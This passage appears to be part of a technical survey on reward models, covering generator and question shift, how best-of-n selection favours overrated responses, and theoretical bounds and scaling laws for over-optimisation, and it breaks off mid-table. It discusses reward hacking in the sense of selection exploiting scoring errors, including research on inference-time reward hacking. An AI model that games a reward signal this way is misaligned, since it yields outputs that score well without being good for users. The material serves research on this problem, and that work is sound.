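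Suppose a clever first step leads a weak model to the right answer in 1 of 16 attempts, and a strong model in 12 of 16. With $\eta = 2$, which Zhang and colleagues used for solutions from their weaker model, the step's label is 0.17 if the weak model completes the solution and 0.88 if the strong model does. Each label is accurate for the model that completed the solution. But a PRM trained on the weak model's label would underrate the step when the strong model wrote it, and might reject a solution that the strong model was about to finish correctly.

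Zhang and colleagues give distribution shift as the likely explanation for one of their results. They trained process reward models on solutions from a Mistral model that solved 28.6% of MATH problems, then used them to re-rank solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Accuracy rose as they added candidates, but more slowly than when the Mistral model wrote the candidates. An outcome reward model, which scores only whole solutions, did worse and lost accuracy on the DeepSeek solutions.

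In a second test, PRMs trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct re-ranked solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, one of the strongest open mathematics models at the time. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B solved 66.2% of MATH-500 with a single attempt. The table gives its accuracy after re-ranking by PRMs trained with the formula above and with two simpler kinds of label. A soft label equals $p$, and a hard label is positive if the step can lead to the right answer.

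| Candidates | Entropy-regularised labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

Re-ranking with any of the three PRMs gave higher accuracy than a single attempt at every number of candidates, so what the PRMs had learned from a weaker model was still useful. But accuracy didn't improve when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, and it fell slightly between 16 and 64 with the PRMs that had simpler labels.

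Generator shift may not explain the lack of further gains, because re-ranking can level off even when the generator stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also saw only modest gains beyond 4 candidates when their DeepSeek-trained PRM scored DeepSeek's own solutions. A smaller PRM trained on the Mistral model's solutions did keep improving that model's own accuracy on MATH-500, from 29.4% to 35.6% with 4 candidates and to 41.9% with 64. But a policy that already solves two-thirds of the problems has fewer mistakes left to correct, and those that remain may be harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found.

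### Unfamiliar questions

Experiments that test a reward model on responses from a new policy often use new prompts too, so it can be hard to tell which change affected accuracy. In LeVine's translation experiment, changing only the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than changing only the prompts. The evidence for mathematics is less clear.

Zhu and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The problems come from four datasets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

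| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the PRMs' low scores on the last two datasets to question shift, since the PRMs had trained mainly on problems like those in the first two. But olympiad problems are also harder for any judge. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model with no special training in grading steps, lost 28 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on PRM800K lost 24, so difficulty alone could account for its decline. Skywork-PRM-7B lost 50 points from a similar GSM8K score, which looks more like a failure to generalise.

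Some of its errors were rejections of good solutions, which are less harmful. It approved 83% of the solutions without mistakes on GSM8K, but only 42% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it also located the mistake in only 14% of the flawed solutions.

Zhu and colleagues then gave their own PRM similar solved questions, similar steps, or both to consult while scoring. The average F1 score across the four datasets was 59.9 with neither, 63.0 with similar steps, 65.0 with similar questions and 65.8 with both. These results are better evidence that the added examples help than of how much each shift hurts. Similar questions helped more than similar steps, but the solved questions include their own steps, so the larger gain may not mean that unfamiliar questions cause more trouble than unfamiliar steps. The paper also reports the results by dataset rather than by the model that wrote each solution.

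### Re-ranking despite a mismatch

The best evidence that reward models can cope with some mismatch comes from *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and their performance in re-ranking 16 responses from one policy. The benchmark's responses came from about 20 other models and some human writers. If every reward model were reliable only on the policies it had learned from, accuracy on this mixture would probably not predict re-ranking performance on a single policy so well.

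The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train this policy with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts it to write responses that score higher. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, having learned from flipped preferences. The other 14 fall into these groups:

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | Re-ranking 16 responses | After reinforcement learning |
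|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (9 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The figures are average scores on two different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

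The three Llama-based reward models were the best at re-ranking, but reinforcement learning with them barely improved the policy, even when Malik and colleagues changed how strongly training held the policy near its starting point. They call these reward models "off-policy", referring to the language model each was built from rather than the source of the responses it was trained on. All three were trained on the Tulu preference data, which included responses from the policy itself, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Their success at re-ranking is therefore little evidence of how reward models perform under generator shift.

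The two models trained only on Skywork data are more informative. Malik and colleagues classify them by their unfamiliar prompts, but the models had almost certainly never seen this policy's responses either, because the Skywork data came out before Tulu 3. They re-ranked about as well as one of the models trained on flipped preferences, which scored 49.8. With the same base model and training settings, two reward models trained on Tulu data scored 53.6 and 53.0 at re-ranking, while the one trained on Skywork data scored 49.2. But the Skywork-trained model scored higher on the benchmark, at 65.6 against 60.0 and 59.1.

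Even with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, a mismatch can thus affect which reward model is the better choice. The difference of about four points may not be due to generator shift alone, because the Skywork data is also smaller and covers different prompts. It still suggests that a developer should try candidate reward models on the actual policy before choosing the one with the highest benchmark score.

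Familiarity can also bias comparisons between policies. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. Those trained on Tulu data also favoured Tulu's responses more. A filter that chooses among responses from several models may therefore favour those from models related to its reward model, for reasons unrelated to quality. Re-ranking isn't affected when one policy writes all the candidates.

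Re-ranking 16 samples is a mild test because the reward model can choose only from responses the policy samples. If the policy writes a certain bad response once in a million attempts, best-of-16 can return it at most about 16 times in a million, however much the reward model overrates it. Reinforcement learning can make the same response common, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have changed. Step-by-step search is also a harder test than best-of-16, because the PRM chooses repeatedly within a single solution.

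The choice of policy made the test even easier. Malik and colleagues considered stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses from these policies were correct to show clear differences between reward models. They therefore chose a weaker policy whose responses varied more in quality. This is sensible for comparing reward models, but it means the correlation of 0.87 comes from a policy that made many mistakes. A stronger policy's mistakes would be rarer and, judging by Zhou and colleagues' results, harder to detect.

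## How best-of-n selection favours scoring errors

Best-of-n re-ranking can make a response at most $n$ times as common as it is among the policy's own samples. This limit protects users well against very rare mistakes when $n$ is 16, but offers little protection when $n$ is in the thousands. Selection shift arises because the increase is largest for the highest-scoring responses, which include the ones that the reward model overrates most.

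### How selection changes the distribution of responses

For a single prompt, let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than response $y$. For $y$ to win, the policy has to sample it, and the other $n-1$ samples all have to score lower, which happens with probability $F(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, so

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

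Selection therefore multiplies a response's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. The formula assumes that no two samples have the same score, which is reasonable if each individual response is rare. The table gives the multiplier for responses at different points in the score distribution:

| Share of responses scoring no higher | $n = 4$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
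| 50% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60 |

With 64 candidates, a response at the 90th percentile of scores is about one-twelfth as likely to be returned as it would be without selection. Half the time, the winner comes from the top 1.1% of scores.

KL divergence summarises the whole change in one number. It is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the responses that best-of-n returns. If $u$ is the winner's position in the score distribution, from 0 to 1, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

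$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives a divergence of 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $n = 16$, 3.17 at $n = 64$ and 5.24 at $n = 512$. At 3.17 nats, the winning response is, on a geometric average, about 24 times as likely under best-of-n selection as under ordinary sampling.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a policy with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, however many samples it draws, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is plausible for essays but not for one-word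 answers.

The multiplier also shows how far selection could push scores away from true rewards. Tang and colleagues' bound on this gap was $C\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ the reward model's typical error. For best-of-n with a reward model trained on the same policy's responses,

$$C = \sqrt{\int_0^1 \left(n u^{n-1}\right)^2 du} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}},$$

which is slightly more than $\sqrt{n/2}$. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the winners' average score could be wrong by up to 0.15 at $n = 4$ and 0.57 at $n = 64$.

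### A rare response that the reward model overrates

Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 responses exactly right, and their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining 1 in 1,000 has a true reward of 0 but gets a score just above 1.

Best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever the policy samples at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. Otherwise it returns the best of $n$ correctly scored responses, and the true reward of that best response averages $n/(n+1)$.

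| Candidates | Chance that a worthless response wins | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| 512 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.02 |

The average true reward peaks at about 31 candidates and then falls, while the winner's score keeps rising towards its maximum. This is over-optimisation.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the flaw. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a worthless response, so the reward model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. More than a third of tests with 500 random pairs would contain no such response.

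Testing re-ranking with a small $n$ may not reveal the flaw either. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top share $\delta$ of scores can alter the average true reward by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$, when rewards range from 0 to 1. Such a flaw has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 in this example. Steady improvement up to 16 candidates is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with 512.

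### Overestimation without decline

In a second example, every response's score is its true reward plus some error. The reward and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

At $n = 64$, the winner's score averages about 3.3, but its true reward averages about 1.7. The true reward and the error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The last column below shows what a perfect reward model would achieve.

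| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The reward model's errors average zero over all responses, but its score for the winner of 64 candidates is about 1.7 too high. That score is therefore a badly misleading estimate of how good the answer is. Re-ranking still works because the winner's true reward rises with every increase in $n$.

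Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal errors. When the means are zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of a high score would be true reward. The 64-candidate winner would then score about 5.2 and have a true reward of about 1.0. More noise makes selection less useful, but the winner's true reward still never falls, on average, as candidates are added. Gao and colleagues did see a decline in their experiments and concluded that this kind of noise couldn't be the whole explanation.

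The second reward model ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for the first. Yet when each model picks from 512 candidates, the second model's pick is truly better than a random response about 96% of the time, compared with about 60% for the first model's pick. Accuracy on random pairs measures how well a reward model ranks typical responses, but best-of-$n$ selection with a large $n$ depends on how well it ranks the few with the highest scores.

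### When errors dominate the highest scores

Both examples follow from one equation. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at position $u$ in the score distribution. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Gui and colleagues prove that if $Q$ never falls as scores rise, $V_n$ never falls as $n$ grows. If $Q$ rises and then falls, $V_n$ has at most one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two further possibilities: true reward may fall from the start, or fall at first and recover later.

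To see why the type of error matters, suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds an independent random error to each. A score of 5 then requires an error of 4 for a good response or 5 for a bad one. The table shows the chance that a response with a given score is good, under three distributions of error:

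| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.9% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace (large errors become exponentially rarer) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law (density proportional to $1/x^4$ for large errors) | 71% | 60% | 51% |

When scoring errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a high score is strong evidence of quality. But an extremely high score provides almost no evidence of quality if the errors follow a power law, because an error of 100 is then almost as likely as one of 99.

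In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider selecting only responses whose score exceeds a threshold, which is similar to best-of-n with a large $n$. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of $x$. If the scoring errors are independent of true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true reward eventually returns to that of an unselected response as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have tails lighter than an exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

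Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true rewards on a bounded scale, a more realistic assumption when the reward measures correctness. As $n$ grows, best-of-n approaches the highest possible true reward with independent normal errors, levels off above the average with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors. So if re-ranking with heavy-tailed errors helps at some moderate $n$, it must eventually get worse as $n$ increases.

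That decline may begin only when the number of candidates is too large to be practical. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's $t$-distribution, which is heavy-tailed but approaches the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward declined within 512 candidates. With 30, it was still rising at 512, even though the theory predicts an eventual decline.

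A small KL divergence also gives less protection against over-optimisation when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the original policy, just by making extremely overrated responses slightly more common. The KL penalty that developers often use in reinforcement learning to prevent over-optimisation would not reliably rule out such a policy.

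Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the sequences they found scored too low and were too improbable to produce the effect. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in one older reward model, but it doesn't rule out a decline, because the reassuring theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

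### Errors that depend on quality

Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if they vary more among bad responses than among good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct responses, and mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$ for incorrect ones.

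Going from one candidate to two helps if a correct response outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, which here means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. With very many candidates, the group with the larger standard deviation supplies the winner, whatever the means. If correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, re-ranking helps at first and later hurts. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly $n^\star$ candidates, where

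$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$. Then $n^\star$ is about 7 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small difference in spread can determine whether the decline begins at a practical number of candidates. Yano and colleagues describe $n^\star$ as an approximate scale, not the exact best choice of $n$.

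They also used six reward models that rank highly on *RewardBench 2* to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had more variable scores. In the normal model, this pattern leads to decline. Whether it does in practice depends on the most extreme scores, which a normal distribution may fit badly even if it fits most scores well.

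Gui and colleagues checked the top scores directly in 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six of them, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. Such failures seem uncommon, but the data contained only 32 responses per prompt, too few to reveal a flaw confined to the top 1%.

Dependence between error and quality doesn't always make true reward decline under selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, model true reward and error as jointly normal and correlated. True reward then keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. This result differs from Yano and colleagues' because the error's random variation in this model is the same size for good and bad responses.

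Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest on the worst responses. Strong selection then drives true reward to its minimum, well below what random choice would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier distinguished this harmful outcome from the milder one in which further optimisation doesn't help.

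The shape of the score distribution alone can't show whether a decline will occur. Mapping the scores to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function would remove any heavy tail, but best-of-n would still choose the same responses. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a cap on $n$ would help. Predictions that also used the correctness of the top responses were much better.

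"Heavy tail" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study scores between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Their advice to select more cautiously under heavy tails therefore doesn't follow from Kwa and colleagues' theorems, which concern rare, extremely large errors.

### Limits on average true reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, avoid assuming any particular distribution of errors. They ask how badly best-of-n could do given only the reward model's typical error and the policy's coverage. For a given prompt, they measure the error as

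$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\right],$$

the mean squared error on responses from the policy itself. They measure coverage by comparing this policy with a better one, $\pi^*$:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

For example, $\pi^*$ could be the original policy restricted to its correct answers. If the original policy is right 10% of the time, each correct answer is ten times as likely under $\pi^*$, so $C^* = 10$. A smaller $C^*$ means better coverage.

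Regret is the average true reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of best-of-n. With rewards between 0 and 1, and once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C^*$, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C^* \log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor.

The first term accounts for the risk that best-of-n finds no good response. Since $C^*$ is an average ratio, at most a share $C^*/n$ of the better policy's responses can be more than $n$ times as likely under that policy as under the original. Best-of-n can't make those responses common enough, because it raises a response's probability at most $n$-fold, but their share shrinks as $n$ grows. The logarithm accounts for the chance that the samples happen to miss good responses.

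The second term accounts for the risk of choosing an overrated response. It follows from the earlier bound on the gap between score and true reward, $n\varepsilon/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$.

The error can be this large. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and $n = 64$. If all the error falls on one response in 64, the reward model can overrate that response by $0.1 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.8$ without increasing the mean squared error. If such responses also outscore all others, best-of-64 selects one about 63% of the time.

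The next table shows the two terms for $C^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It leaves out the constant and the logarithm, so only the shape is meaningful.

| Candidates | Risk of not finding a good response | Risk of choosing an overrated one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

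With the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in the worst case. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their more cautious selection rule comes within a constant factor of this limit. If a reward model's error fell by a factor of eight, best-of-n's guarantee would improve only fourfold, while the best possible guarantee would improve eightfold.

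Best-of-n does better if the ratio $\pi^*/\pi$ has a modest upper limit across all responses, not just a modest average. The first term then shrinks exponentially with $n$, and a well-chosen $n$ comes close to the best possible guarantee. The policy restricted to its correct answers meets this condition because every correct answer has a ratio of 10. But for many other comparison policies, the largest ratio is far above the average.

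These are worst-case results. For each $n$, some reward model with the given error performs this badly, but performance with a particular reward model may never decline as $n$ grows. The bound would be the same for a reward model with equal error that consisted only of harmless noise.

### Limits on win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues make best-of-n look worse than it should by measuring success as average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a random response from the policy, with ties counting half. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate language models by comparison too, so the numerical value of true reward may never be observable.

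They also replace the mean squared error with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of random pairs from the policy that the reward model ranks wrongly. Doubling every score would change the squared error but not the pairwise error or which response best-of-n selects.

For coverage, they use the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the original policy's, written $\mathcal{E}_M$. When the original policy is right 10% of the time and $\pi^*$ gives only its correct answers, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is 60% at $M = 4$ and zero from $M = 10$ upwards. They prove that

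$$\text{win-rate regret} \lesssim n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The first term grows with $n$ because selection can make any response, and therefore wrongly ranked pairs, up to $n$ times as common. The second shrinks because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good response. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can improve on a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

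This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two papers make different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the policy |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error | Share of random pairs ranked wrongly |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of $M$ times the policy's |
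| Harm from a large $n$ | Grows as $\sqrt n$ | Grows as $n$ |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ | Can fall short of the best method | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

The choice between average reward and win rate matters most when a few responses are far better than the rest. Suppose nearly all responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, but one in 1,000 has a true reward of 1. A method that always returns the best ordinary response gets 0.9 less true reward than the rare response would give, yet it beats 99.9% of random responses. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare responses like this, which barely affect the win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

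Win rate seems a sensible measure for everyday writing, where users mainly want a better answer than usual. It is less suitable where some mistakes are much worse than others, because a slightly dull answer and a dangerous one can each count as one loss.

The example with one worthless response in 1,000 can be used to check both harm terms. Its mean squared error is about 0.001 and its pairwise error is about 0.002. The actual gap is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true reward.

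| Candidates | Actual gap | $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$ | $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

Both terms overstate the gap, but they correctly predict that the flaw becomes serious as $n$ approaches 1,000. The pairwise bound is much less useful when errors are independent and normal. The pairwise error is then 25%, so $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at four candidates. The bound is uninformative from that point on, even though true reward keeps rising.

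Sriraman and Block agree that too large an $n$ can still cause over-optimisation, and they too propose a selection rule that avoids it. Choosing $n$ from either bound would require knowing the reward model's error and the policy's coverage on each prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

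## What experiments show as the number of candidates grows

In theory, average true reward can rise steadily, level off or fall as best-of-n draws more candidates. Experiments have produced all three results.

### Early evidence of a peak

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI measured a decline on school mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve word problems and sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. The verifier was an outcome reward model, and it learned from the same generator whose solutions it later ranked, so generator shift can't explain its failures.

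With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on new problems rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. They also found that a small verifier could rank a large generator's solutions well, and suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics may separate typical right and wrong solutions but fail on the few with the highest scores.

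The number of candidates at which quality starts to decline depends on the score used to choose among them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an earlier test with up to 2,048 candidate summaries. Selecting by ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a human-written summary, worked much worse than selecting by a learned reward model, and its results started to decline at a much smaller number of candidates.

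### A law fitted to a synthetic gold standard

Measuring such curves precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a model in place of people:

1. They took OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, called it the "gold" model, and defined its score as the true reward.
2. The gold model compared pairs of responses from a policy and always preferred the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 labelled comparisons.
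3. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They ran best-of-n with each trained model and recorded the gold score of the winners.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy. The average gold score of the winners closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where an unselected response scores 0 on average and one unit is the standard deviation of gold scores. The constant $\alpha$ determines how much the first bit of selection helps, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit erodes. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where $R = \alpha^2/4\beta$.

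Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, so its success wasn't just a matter of fitting a curve to known results. The table shows what the formula gives for two made-up reward models, both with $\alpha = 1$:

| Candidates | $d$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.25$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
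| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

Halving $\beta$ moves the peak from about 150 candidates to about 24 million, because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. The gain also falls slowly after the peak. With the worse reward model, sampling 16 candidates gives 90% of the best possible gain, and sampling 1,000 still gives 95%.

In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the reward model's size, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

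A larger policy didn't make over-optimisation worse. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from selection because its responses were already better without it. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to selection moving responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Their formula describes the decline without identifying which responses cause it.

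### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

These experiments measure how well one model imitates another under selection. If the gold model overrates long answers, the trained reward models will learn the same bias. Best-of-n will then select longer answers, and the gold score will rise even if people like the answers less. Human preference could therefore start to decline earlier than the measured curve suggests. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this source of over-optimisation.

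The gold and trained models were also all built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes, which would make the trained models look more reliable than they are. Human labels are noisier than the gold model's labels, which never contradict each other.

The mathematics experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers could check each final answer against the known one. The decline appeared there too, so it isn't merely a product of the synthetic design. But the result doesn't confirm that the same formula would describe human preferences.

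### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that selection may use.

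Their argument starts from a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a share $p$ of them relevant. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the data provide information about roughly $2pM$ relevant ones. For every other response, the best guess is the average. Even perfect knowledge of those $2pM$ responses would allow a gain of at most

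$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}.$$

A separate argument shows that a policy with divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, the data limit the gain more tightly than this bound does, and Aouad and colleagues recommend choosing a $K$ of about that size. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. It may grow more slowly, because the gain they prove achievable stops increasing when $K$ reaches about $\log(p\sqrt{M})$.

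This theory limits how much selection can help, but doesn't show that further selection does harm. Its proofs use a reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so selecting harder by those scores never lowers true reward on average. This isn't guaranteed for a trained neural network, which may give a high score to a response that its training data contain almost no information about.

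To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each reward model reached at any $n$ they tried. For the smallest reward models, the fits were as follows, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be perfect:

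| Peak gain as a linear function of | $R^2$ |
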